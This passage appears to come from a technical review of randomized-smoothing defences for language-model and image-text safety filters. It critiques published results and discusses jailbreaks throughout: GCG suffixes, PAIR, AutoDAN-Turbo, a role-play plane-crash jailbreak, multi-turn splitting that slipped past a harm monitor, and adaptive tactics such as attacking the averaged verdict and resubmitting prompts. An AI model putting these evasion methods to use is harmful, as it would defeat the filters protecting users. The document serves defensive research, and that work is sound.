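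A filter could block a pair only if the guard labels at least four of its 10,000 noisy copies unsafe. If the guard wrongly flagged one in a thousand noisy copies of a harmless meme, this rule would block the meme 99% of the time. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the rule would block the meme about 2% of the time. Finding where LLaVA-Guard lies in this range would require running the complete procedure on a large set of harmless pairs.

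### How many copies are enough

Certifying one pair with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Nearly all of that time went into running LLaVA-Guard, and calculating the certificate took less than a second. The joint method is slower because it tests several token budgets, each with its own image radius. A faster implementation of the model's attention step cut the time by about 30% without changing the certificate. A one-shot version for suffixes of up to eight tokens took 44 seconds, but the average image radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average token budget from 1.48 to 1.23.

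Seferis and colleagues studied how far one can reduce the number of copies when the smoothed model writes free text instead of a label. Counting votes makes no sense if every wording is a separate class, so they group the answers in one of three ways. A judge model can label each answer harmful or harmless. If the model controls a robot, each answer corresponds to one of a fixed list of actions, such as opening the gripper. For other tasks, the judge compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any with the same meaning.

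If the judge is wrong with probability e in either direction, and q is a lower bound on the share of answers it puts in the winning class, the corrected bound is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944, so leaving out the correction only makes the certificate smaller. This does not hold if the judge errs mostly in one direction, as in the earlier example.

For a majority vote, Seferis and colleagues estimate that N copies retain this fraction of the average radius one would get with unlimited copies:

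1 − 1.64·z/√N

Here z depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 at 99.9%. The estimate assumes that nearly all inputs have a winning share of at least 70%. By this formula, 1,000 copies retain about 84% of the radius that 100,000 would give, and 100 copies retain 47%. The paper claims that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with minimal loss. This is therefore reasonable for a hundredth (1,000 copies) but too optimistic for a thousandth (100 copies).

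They tested the estimate on LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight model that answers questions about images, with harmful requests from an earlier study of image jailbreaks, and used Google's Gemma 2 to judge the answers. With σ = 0.5, using 100 copies instead of 10,000 cut the average radius by about half and certified accuracy by about 15%. Compared with 1,000 copies, the radius was about 60% as large and certified accuracy was about 10% lower. One of the four requests they show in detail got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers, and a few copies would have been enough to predict this.

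The copies don't depend on one another, so a processor can handle many in parallel. On four NVIDIA A100 processors, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38. These tests added noise only to the image, and smoothing the image alone offers no protection against a reworded request.

For a filter like LLaVA-Guard, fewer copies would affect the image and text budgets differently. This table shows the most that a unanimous vote can certify against each kind of change separately, with the threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵, σ = 1.0, β = 0.25 and 99% confidence. The token figures use the masking formula:

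| Copies | Image radius | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 6 |

Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 reduces the image radius by less than a quarter but the token budget by more than half. The token budget shrinks more because it depends on ruling out a small share of "safe" votes, which a small sample can't do.

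Clearing a harmless pair at this threshold takes about 100,000 copies, as it does for text alone. At the speed of the one-shot version, that would take more than seven minutes per pair.

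## Fluent jailbreaks and attackers who know the defence

Smoothing works against GCG suffixes because changing a few characters stops the suffix from working but leaves the request in front of it readable. A fluent jailbreak misleads the model with ordinary prose, which stays as readable under noise as any other prose. Noise strong enough to stop the attack therefore also makes ordinary questions unreadable.

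If this is right, a fluent attack should lose its effect about as fast as the model loses its usefulness. The SmoothLLM results in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* allow a rough check. The table shows each rate with SmoothLLM as a share of its value without the defence. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies in readable text.

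| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 9% | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 50% | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 75% | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 61% | 88% | 70% |

In seven of the eight comparisons with a fluent attack, smoothing reduced the model's accuracy by at least as large a proportion as it reduced the attack's success. GCG lost nearly all of its success on two models. It kept more of its success on Qwen2.5, but it had worked in only 19% of attempts there before smoothing, and some of those successes may not have depended on the suffix. IFEval is a strict test of usefulness, so smoothing probably harmed answers to simpler questions less than the IFEval column suggests.

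### An audit with 100 public jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested the same idea on newer models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They call a jailbreak semantic if it reads as ordinary language and would still work if any short stretch were removed. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. One asks the model to play the survivors of a plane crash, including a weapons manufacturer and a pharmacologist, who trade information for food. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens.

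For each defence, the researchers wrote down the assumption it relies on and the pattern they expected if fluent attacks violated that assumption. They say they fixed these predictions before inspecting the results. They then ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models | Mean of all six |
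|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| SemanticSmooth | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.53% |

No defence protected both vulnerable models well. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, because the attacks were at least as fluent as harmless prompts.

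The researchers predicted that erasing more text would make no difference to erase-and-check's results. They erased up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and the success rate was 13.16% every time. In 84% of the records, the filter labelled every version of the prompt safe. It evidently didn't detect the harm in the complete story, so shortening the story couldn't help.

For the other 16% of the records, the audit reports that every erased version was unsafe, yet it counts 91 of these 283 records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the version, erase-and-check would have blocked all 283, since it blocks a prompt when any version is flagged. Counting the 91 as blocked would lower the mean attack success rate to about 8%.

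Self-denoised smoothing masked 30% of each prompt and had the same model fill the gaps. When Ji and colleagues tested it on Vicuna, that mask rate was enough to stop every GCG prompt. A role-play story is harder to disrupt because the visible 70% largely determines what belongs in the gaps, so a competent repair restores the attack. SemanticSmooth has the same difficulty, because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. The audit suggests that a paraphrase may occasionally even help the attacker by wording the request in a way the model hasn't learned to refuse.

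### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit is a preprint. Four of its six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse, and any improvement in the averages had to come from the other two. The means with and without SmoothLLM differ by 11 conversations out of 600. None of the changes in the mean is statistically significant by the kind of test the audit uses.

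Results may also have varied considerably from run to run. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so they can't make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% for Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Unless the test passed altered prompts on to the model, these increases must come from variation in the models' answers or in the judge's labels. If such variation can produce an 11-point change, Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM is much less striking.

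The statistical evidence for that rise is weak too. The audit gives a p-value of about 0.03, but its table covers 30 combinations of a model and a defence, and one or two of those would reach 0.05 by chance. The audit doesn't correct for this. A simple correction, dividing 0.05 by 30, would require a p-value below 0.002.

The test also treats the defended and undefended results as if they came from different prompts, although both came from the same 100. A paired test would use the prompts whose outcome changed. Its p-value could be anywhere from below 0.001 to nearly 0.1, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction, which the audit doesn't report.

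To explain the Phi-4 result, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy suggest that random characters make the text noisier but leave the story understandable, and that a model whose refusals were trained on clean text may then refuse less often. If so, more noise should make borderline models even less safe, but they didn't test this.

Voting could explain part of the rise even if refusals did not weaken. If Phi-4 answers a certain prompt harmfully in 75% of tries, a vote over ten copies comes out as "jailbreak" 92% of the time. That is about the largest relative increase voting can produce, and it would raise a success rate of 24% to at most 30%. The remaining 8 points would need another cause, which might be chance.

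The fall in the attack success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing, is better supported. It remains significant after the correction (p < 0.001) and is twice as large as the Phi-4 rise, which the audit wrongly describes as the largest single-turn effect in the study. The researchers had predicted that results with this defence would follow the undefended model's, but for Granite they didn't. The audit therefore gives good reason to expect that fluent attacks often succeed despite smoothing, but it doesn't establish that smoothing never helps against them.

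The audit didn't measure how often the defences made models refuse or misunderstand harmless prompts, so it is hard to say what happened to Granite. It may have recognised more of the harmful requests once the story had gaps, or it may have been unable to follow it. Of the 600 conversations with self-denoised smoothing, 43 ended in technical errors and don't count in the results.

All the labels come from Llama Guard 3 8B. Three people checked a subset, but the audit doesn't include how often they agreed with the model. A systematic error in the model's labels could shift every rate in the table.

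### What the developers of the defences found

Robey and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for SmoothLLM, which cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, far more than on Vicuna and GPT-4. The Disrupt-and-Rectify paper later found a drop only from 56% to 34% on the same model, though the two studies used different sets of harmful requests. Robey and colleagues also tried a range of noise levels and numbers of copies, and in their main comparison they reported the best-performing combination, which an operator couldn't have known in advance.

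The Disrupt-and-Rectify paper tested several defences on the same models, and these are its results for Vicuna. In the third column, PAIR ran against the protected model.

| Defence | PAIR, written for the unprotected model | PAIR, run against the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
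| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 22% | 28% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check stopped most PAIR prompts here but made almost no difference in the audit. The filter probably explains much of the difference. The PAIR example in the paper tells a story about a security expert, but then openly asks for a program that takes control of other people's devices. A filter can recognise that request without erasing anything. The audit's prompts surround the request with hundreds of tokens of fiction, and some mention it only as an example of what the characters might be asked.

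Erase-and-check also halved Vicuna's IFEval score, presumably by rejecting harmless instructions. The rewriting defences preserved nearly all of the score and reduced PAIR's success rate to about a fifth of its former level. That is much better than anything in the audit, but the models, attacks and judges all differ, and the team that ran this comparison included its own method. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded in more than a third of attempts against every defence in the table.

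### Attacking the average

The audit took its prompts from public websites. They weren't written with a particular defence in mind, so the attacks weren't adaptive. An adaptive attack is a harder test, and against a randomised defence it has to target the right quantity.

The noise is different every time, so a single success is weak evidence that an attack works. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate suffixes, each of which fools the classifier in 30% of noisy copies. If the attacker tries each suffix on a single copy, about 300 will seem to work, but a SmoothLLM-style vote over ten copies would still stop any one of them 95% of the time. A search that keeps whatever fooled the last noisy copy therefore selects mostly for luck, and a defence that withstands such a search may look much stronger than it is.

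The attacker should instead look for a changed input that lowers the average verdict, estimated from many noisy copies as the filter does. With 100 copies, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to tell a suffix that fools the classifier on 30% of copies from one that fools it on 70%. Measuring smaller improvements takes more copies.

Averaging makes the attacker's search slower. According to Robey and colleagues, GCG takes about 90 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 processor to find one suffix for an undefended model, while SmoothLLM takes about four seconds to process a prompt. If the attacker runs ten copies for every query, the search takes about 15 hours. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker therefore has to do most of the computation. This is true of optimised suffixes, but someone who copies a fluent jailbreak from a website does not need to run a search.

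Random noise also gives an attacker repeated chances. If a prompt gets past the ten-copy vote 5% of the time, someone who submits it 15 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Published success rates usually measure a single submission, so they understate the risk wherever users can try again.

SmoothLLM is also hard to attack directly with GCG, because gradients can't pass through its random character changes. Robey and colleagues instead attacked a substitute that applies the noise to tokens, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ones made for an undefended model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same finding with the same settings, so it adds no independent evidence.

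An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so this knowledge should never make them weaker. The finding that they were no stronger therefore shows only that this substitute gave them no useful information about SmoothLLM. A better substitute might, and an attacker who understood the defence could also use a story instead of a suffix.

The PAIR test in the Disrupt-and-Rectify paper is adaptive only in a limited sense. PAIR received answers from the protected model, but it was not told how the defence worked or made to estimate an average. Most of the resulting changes in success rate were too small to show whether adapting helped. Every PAIR percentage in the paper is an even number, which suggests 50 requests per test, so a difference of two points would be a single request. On GPT-3.5, the success rate against SemanticSmooth with a learned choice of rewrite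 fell from 24% to 22% when PAIR ran against the defence.

### An adaptive attack on the text-and-image filter

Delattre and colleagues did aim at the average. Their attack on the smoothed LLaVA-Guard alternated between changing the text suffix and changing the image, and each step tried to raise the estimated share of noisy copies that the guard labelled safe. They estimated that share from 1,000 copies and ran 20 rounds on 20 pairs. The attack first stayed within each pair's certified budget, then went beyond it:

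| Attack budget | Reported "Safe" rate |
|---|---|
| The certified budget | 74.3% |
| Image change 1.5 times as large | 75.3% |
| Image change 3 times as large | 76.6% |
| Two more tokens | 76.4% |
| Four more tokens | 90.2% |

The paper explains the last column in two incompatible ways. One sentence defines it as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the decision threshold. If so, the attack would have beaten the filter in three quarters of trials within the certified budget, which would contradict the certificate. The rest of the discussion treats the column as the average share of noisy copies labelled safe, and only this reading fits the paper's conclusion. Even then, the description of the experiment isn't quite right, because an average over 20 pairs with 1,000 copies each couldn't produce these exact percentages.

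On the second reading, about 26% of the copies were still labelled unsafe at the certified budget. The filter flags a pair when that share exceeds 0.0046%, so the share was more than 5,000 times the threshold. The defence held because the threshold is so low. Under a majority vote, the pair would have passed, since about 74% of its copies were labelled "safe".

If a certificate was valid, no attack within the certified budget could have succeeded. Each certificate has a 1% chance of being based on an unlucky sample. Apart from that, a successful attack within the budget would have revealed an error in the proof or the program, so this part of the experiment checks the implementation. Attacks beyond the budget are more informative about the filter, because they can show how much robustness it has beyond what the proof guarantees.

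By that standard, the certificates look cautious. Tripling the image change had almost no effect. Adding four more tokens had a larger effect, but on average about 10% of the copies were still classified as unsafe. That average could hide failures, though, because with a mean of 90.2%, as many as 18 of the 20 pairs could have reached 100% "safe".

Testing 1,000 copies also could not have confirmed that the attack succeeded. Even if the guard labelled all of them safe, the true unsafe share could be as high as 0.46% at 99% confidence, which is 100 times the threshold. Confirming success would take about 100,000 copies per pair. Twenty rounds is also a modest effort compared with the 500 steps that Robey and colleagues used for each GCG suffix.

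Delattre and colleagues note that many defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, have worked less well against attackers who adapted to them.

### Attacks outside every budget

A certificate is most useful against attacks that stay close to a text the filter already flags, whether that text is a plain request or a well-known jailbreak. If the filter recognises a jailbreak, an operator can certify it, and the filter will then also catch copies with a few tokens replaced. This would be useful because many people reuse jailbreaks they find online.

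A newly written story changes far more tokens than such a budget allows. Suppose a plain request is padded to 400 tokens, the average length in the audit, and a fluent jailbreak differs from it in 380 positions. With the threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵, a masking certificate would require hiding at least 97.4% of the tokens. Each copy would keep about ten tokens of the story, and the filter would have to flag nearly all of these fragments. Noise on embeddings also falls far short. At GPT-J's average token distance, 380 replacements move the vectors by about 28, while the largest radius calculated earlier for tolerable noise was 0.31.

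More noise or more computation wouldn't solve this. Many harmless questions are only a few tokens away from the plain request, while the plane-crash story is hundreds of tokens away. A budget large enough to include the story would therefore make the filter flag nearly every text of up to 400 tokens. The same is true of translations, requests that use code words throughout, and new pictures that carry the same message as a prohibited one.

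An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of them harmful by itself. In the audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy ran 6,000 conversations, each splitting a request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations overall and 76% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt. The monitor was running, but there was no undefended comparison, so we can infer little about its effect from these figures.

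The monitor added up harm scores across turns and raised an alarm when the total became too high. The researchers chose this rule because the published monitoring method they were testing didn't specify one. Their version caught 12% of the successful attacks and flagged 15% of the other conversations, while the original had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark. Adding up scores works only if the turns of an attack score higher than ordinary turns, and in these conversations they mostly didn't. A certificate for each message would have the same gap, since it could guarantee a "safe" or "unsafe" label for every turn without covering whether the turns are harmful in combination.

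## How smoothing removes the small features that safety decisions rest on

Smoothing can make a filter miss harmful requests that nobody has tried to disguise. Averaging a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input weakens the effect of small features, whether they are an attacker's suffix or the one word that makes a request harmful. Two formulas show how much of that effect remains, one for Gaussian noise and one for masked tokens.

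### A wave under Gaussian noise

Suppose a classifier's score rises and falls like a wave, cos(ωx), as the input x moves in one direction. The frequency ω describes how quickly the score changes along the way. It has nothing to do with stripes or textures in a picture. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

average of cos(ω(x + noise)) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · cos(ωx)

The peaks stay in place but become lower. At σω = 1 the wave keeps 61% of its height, at σω = 2 it keeps 14%, and at σω = 3, where σ is about half a wavelength, it keeps 1%. A complicated score is a sum of many waves, so smoothing keeps its broad slopes and removes its ripples. This is why Mohapatra and colleagues call smoothing a low-pass filter.

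Lowering a wave doesn't change any labels when the wave is the whole score, because the score stays on the same side of zero, but it can change them when the rest of the input looks harmless. Suppose a score above zero means "unsafe", the general topic of a request contributes −0.3, and a decisive detail contributes +1.0. The total is 0.7 without noise and 0.31 at σω = 1. The label changes at σω ≈ 1.55, and at σω = 2 the total is −0.16, so the filter lets the request through.

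When the input has many coordinates, ω is a vector, and its length replaces the single frequency. A score that varies slowly along every coordinate can therefore be very sensitive to noise. If ω is 1 along each of 4,096 coordinates, its length is 64, and noise of σ = 0.04 reduces the wave to 4% of its height.

### Signals that need several tokens at once

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) worked out the corresponding rule for masking in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They study explanations that list the words or image patches a classifier's decision depends on, and ask whether the decision stays the same when more of the input becomes visible.

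The classifier's score can be written as a sum over sets of tokens, where each set has a weight that counts only when all its tokens are visible. If masking keeps each token with probability λ = 1 − β, where β is the corruption rate, a set of k tokens is fully visible in a fraction λᵏ of the masked copies. Averaging over the copies therefore multiplies the set's weight by λᵏ.

A request may be harmful only because it combines an action, a target and a quantity. If a classifier flags the request exactly when it sees all three, then at λ = 0.75 it flags only 42% of the copies. The majority vote therefore labels the request safe, even though the classifier is right about the complete text. Running more copies doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 42% more precise.

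| Tokens needed together | Flagged at λ = 0.9 | Flagged at λ = 0.75 | Flagged at λ = 0.5 | Masking at which a majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 73% | 42% | 13% | 21% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% | 3% | 13% |

No masking rate lets a majority vote both recognise a request that depends on even one particular token and certify the prompt against a replaced token. The program must mask fewer than half of the tokens for the vote to recognise the request, but more than half for it to certify the prompt.

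### Exceptions disappear too

Some words make a request harmless. For example, removing "never" from "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" leaves "Which cleaning products should I mix?" In the sum over token sets, such words have negative weights.

Suppose a classifier flags the word "kill" unless it can also see "process", so that it correctly passes "How do I kill a Python process?" Its score is 1 if "kill" is visible, minus 1 if both words are. On the complete text that is zero. After masking, the average is

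λ − λ² = λ(1 − λ)

because the single word loses less than the pair. At λ = 0.75 the classifier flags 19% of the copies of a harmless question. A majority vote still passes it, but a filter with the threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵ blocks it.

Comparing this question with the three-token harmful request shows a more serious problem:

| Tokens masked | Harmful request, copies flagged | Harmless question, copies flagged |
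|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 9% |
| 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 50% | 13% | 25% |

Once the program masks more than about 38% of the tokens, the harmless question gets more "unsafe" votes than the harmful request, so no threshold can flag the request without also flagging the question.

### Probes that react to words and phrasing

Whether real classifiers behave like these examples depends on what they have learned to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in language models from three families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with at least 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. A word-counting classifier, which uses no language model, exceeded 95% on most of the same pairings.

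The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and data set, the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts to sound unlike the originals, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two test sets compared. The probes had largely learned how harmful test questions are phrased. They also reacted to single words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test set that includes "How to kill a Python process".

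The probes also missed most of the harmful prompts from two collections that weren't in their training data, detecting at most 43% of them and in several cases almost none.

These results apply to probes whose harmless training examples were ordinary instructions and trivia questions. Such a probe could do well without learning the difference between a bomb and bread. A probe trained on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples might use more of the meaning in the activations.

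The results suggest that smoothing noise could make such probes worse. Masking scales the effect of a single trigger word by λ, but it scales the effect of a combination of k words by the smaller factor λᵏ, and the request's meaning depends on such a combination. The smoothed classifier would therefore depend more on trigger words than the original did. Wang and colleagues didn't smooth their probes, so this prediction still needs to be tested. A probe that reacts to phrasing could also have a large certified radius, because changing the noun after a phrase such as "step-by-step instructions for" leaves the phrase intact.

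### What LLaVA-Guard still detects under noise

Delattre and colleagues measured the loss directly on their caption-picture pairs. LLaVA-Guard flags every pair when there is no noise, so smoothed accuracy here is the detection rate and starts at 100%.

| Where the token noise goes | Image noise σ | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0 | 100% | 75.71% | 32.38% | 3.81% |
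| Whole text | 1.0 | 88.57% | 68.10% | 32.86% | 2.38% |
| Suffix only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.85% | 88.84% |
| Suffix only | 1.0 | 91.85% | 91.85% | 90.99% | 84.98% |

Replacing one token in ten at random made the smoothed guard miss a quarter of the pairs, and replacing half made it miss 96%. Image noise did far less damage, at least after a denoiser had cleaned the images.

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 210 for the whole text and out of 233 for the suffix, so the two halves of the table cover somewhat different pairs. The gap between 3.81% and 88.84% is too large for this difference to explain. Even with the caption intact, random words after it made the guard miss 26 of the 233 pairs at β = 0.5.

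Delattre and colleagues don't state the decision threshold for these figures, but it can hardly have been the 4.6×10⁻⁵ they use for certificates. At β = 0.1, about 4% of the copies of a 30-token caption are unchanged, which is 900 times that threshold. The guard would flag those copies as it flagged the original, so with that threshold detection would be close to 100%. The figures look more like the result of a majority vote.

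If they are, the masking formula gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the verdicts depend on. A majority vote preserves a verdict that needs up to two particular tokens at β = 0.25, and up to six at β = 0.1. By this estimate, about a third of the pairs depend on one or two tokens and another 43% on three to six. These shares are approximate because random replacement, unlike masking, can also introduce a word that misleads the guard.

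This fits Delattre and colleagues' observation that changing one or two tokens often switches the verdict. They infer this from small certified budgets, which is weaker evidence because a missing certificate doesn't prove that a successful change exists. In the meme captioned "Look how many people love you", for example, replacing "love" with "hate" can turn LLaVA-Guard's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". The guard would then be passing the openly hostile version, and the label would depend on a single word in a way that has little to do with harm.

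In the comparison with MMCert, which hides random parts of both the caption and the picture, the average unsafe share fell from 12% when half of each was kept to 5.6% with a fifth and 3.3% with a tenth. Delattre and colleagues say this happens because several cues must survive together. If the unsafe signal needed three parts, the share would be 12.5% with half kept, close to the measured 12%, but only 0.8% with a fifth and 0.1% with a tenth. Some caption-picture pairs probably depend on fewer parts, and some fragments may look unsafe on their own.

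The researchers argue that additive noise, unlike hiding, preserves the connection between caption and picture. The table supports this for image noise but not for token noise over the whole caption, which eliminated nearly all detections at β = 0.5.

### A classifier that fell to chance

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report an even sharper collapse. They tested what happens to a safety classifier when the company updates the language model underneath it. They took 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and used the vector that a Qwen model computes for each comment's last token. After training a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to detect toxicity from these vectors, they shifted the vectors of the test comments without changing the classifier.

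At σ = 0.02, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. The classifier remained confident, with its average confidence falling only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its errors, it gave the wrong label a probability above 80%. An operator who monitored only confidence would probably not have noticed the failure.

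Sahoo and colleagues describe the shift as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. That isn't what their appendix describes. They scale each vector to length 1 and then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every one of its 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of

0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.60

which turns the vector by about 31 degrees. So a classifier failed after noise more than half as long as the vector itself, which is much less surprising than failing after a turn of 1 degree.

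Some of the results are still hard to explain even with the larger noise. The paper treats its estimated signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 as the point of failure. But this is a ratio of squared quantities, so a typical score would lie 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary and keep its correct sign 95% of the time. The real noise must have been much larger relative to the scores. This may be because the comments' vectors are similar to one another. If two of them typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the natural variation in each coordinate is only about 0.011, roughly half of the added noise.

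In another version of the test, the researchers moved every vector by the same amount in one fixed direction, and ROC-AUC again ended near 50%. Such a shift adds the same number to every comment's score, so it can't change their order, and ROC-AUC depends only on that order. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards can change the order, but probably not enough to explain a ROC-AUC near 50%. Someone should rerun the published code before anyone relies on this result.

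None of these tests involved smoothing, because the classifier read each comment once, with one draw of noise. For a linear classifier, the noise in the score has an average of zero and largely disappears when an operator averages over many noisy copies. Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the score. A single reading then has the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 84% for an average over 100 copies and 99.9% for an average over 1,000. The operator would also see the individual votes split almost evenly, a warning that the confidence of a single reading doesn't give.

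Smoothing averages out only the noise that the operator adds. A model update changes the vectors before that noise is added, so every noisy copy includes the change. The study is therefore a reason to retest a probe after every update, but it provides little evidence about whether smoothing works. It also compares a small base model with a larger instruction-tuned one, so the difference in size could equally explain why toxic comments were harder to separate, which the study attributes to safety training.

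### Small classes lose the most

The damage from averaging is also uneven. Mohapatra and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained each classifier on noise of the same strength as in the test:

| σ | Accuracy on the worst category | Accuracy on the best category | Average certified radius of correctly labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
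| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 |

More noise can leave a classifier much less accurate on some classes than on others, although the last column alone makes more noise look better. In one run, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% as σ rose from 0.12 to 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68%. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this gap "a serious fairness issue" that must be solved before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

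Classifiers that had not been trained on noise failed almost completely. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the categories and 98% on one, so the smoothed classifier must have given nearly every picture the same label.

Smoothing removes small features because it shrinks narrow regions. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with two classes, any region that lies entirely on one side of some flat boundary shrinks unless it fills that whole side, so the effect is not limited to isolated pockets. In most filters, harmful requests probably occupy the smaller region, since there are far more ways to write a harmless text. The errors caused by a majority vote would then mostly be harmful requests that the filter misses.

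Smoothing can instead cause false alarms if the classifier treats damaged text as suspicious, as happened with Llama 2 and short fragments in the erase-and-check experiments. LLaVA-Guard's policy, by contrast, requires the label "safe" when the intent is ambiguous, which may be why noise on its captions led to so many misses. Lost detail might also have contributed to Phi-4 giving harmful answers more often with SmoothLLM, although that result could be chance.

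"Unsafe" also covers many kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons. If smoothing affects these the way it affected cats and ships, a filter could stop recognising one rare kind and still have a good overall detection rate. An operator would notice this only by measuring detection separately for each kind.

### When the evidence is redundant

Smoothing costs little when an input contains the same evidence several times. Suppose a text has m separate phrases, each of three tokens, and any one of them is enough to show that it is harmful. The classifier flags a masked copy with probability

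1 − (1 − λ³)ᵐ

At λ = 0.75 this is 42% for one phrase, 67% for two, 81% for three and 94% for five. Repeating the phrase once is enough to win the majority vote.

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, which they define as keeping at least half of the image patches or text tokens, largely preserved accuracy. They tested image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 examples from six sets of tweets, including sets for hate speech and offensive language. Accuracy probably changed little because a photograph of a turtle has many patches that show part of the turtle, and an abusive tweet often contains more than one abusive word.

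Accuracy declined more gradually for RoBERTa and the vision transformer than for the older image networks. Jin and colleagues think this is because transformers are trained with random masking, so they have already processed text with gaps.

Mild smoothing also gives only a weak guarantee. The guarantee the paper compares against covers at most 1/(2λ) additional features, which is one feature at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 0.25, where accuracy had already fallen considerably. The paper's own guarantees concern only which parts of an unchanged input are visible, so they don't cover an attacker who writes new words.

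The most favourable results come from malware detection. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, describe each program file by 2,381 numbers, such as how often each byte occurs, what the file header contains and which libraries the program uses. They sort these features into related groups of about 50. During training they erase some groups and add noise to some of the remaining features. In use, the classifier labels 50 noisy copies of the input and the result is decided by vote. They also tried a version for MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, adding noise to the byte embeddings.

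| Classifier | Accuracy, clean files | Malware detected, clean files | Accuracy at 40% noise | Malware detected at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 99.75% | 99.77% | 90.28% | 86.97% |
| Feature-based, smoothed | 99.81% | 99.87% | 99.32% | 99.62% |
| MalConv | 98.70% | 99.26% | 65.54% | 100% |
| MalConv, smoothed | 98.33% | 97.11% | 94.76% | 99.56% |

Smoothing did not worsen the feature-based classifier's performance on clean files. A malicious program leaves traces in its header, text strings and list of libraries, and erasing one group of features leaves the others. Smoothing harmed MalConv more. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of malware it missed rose from 0.7% to 2.9%, while its false alarms fell.

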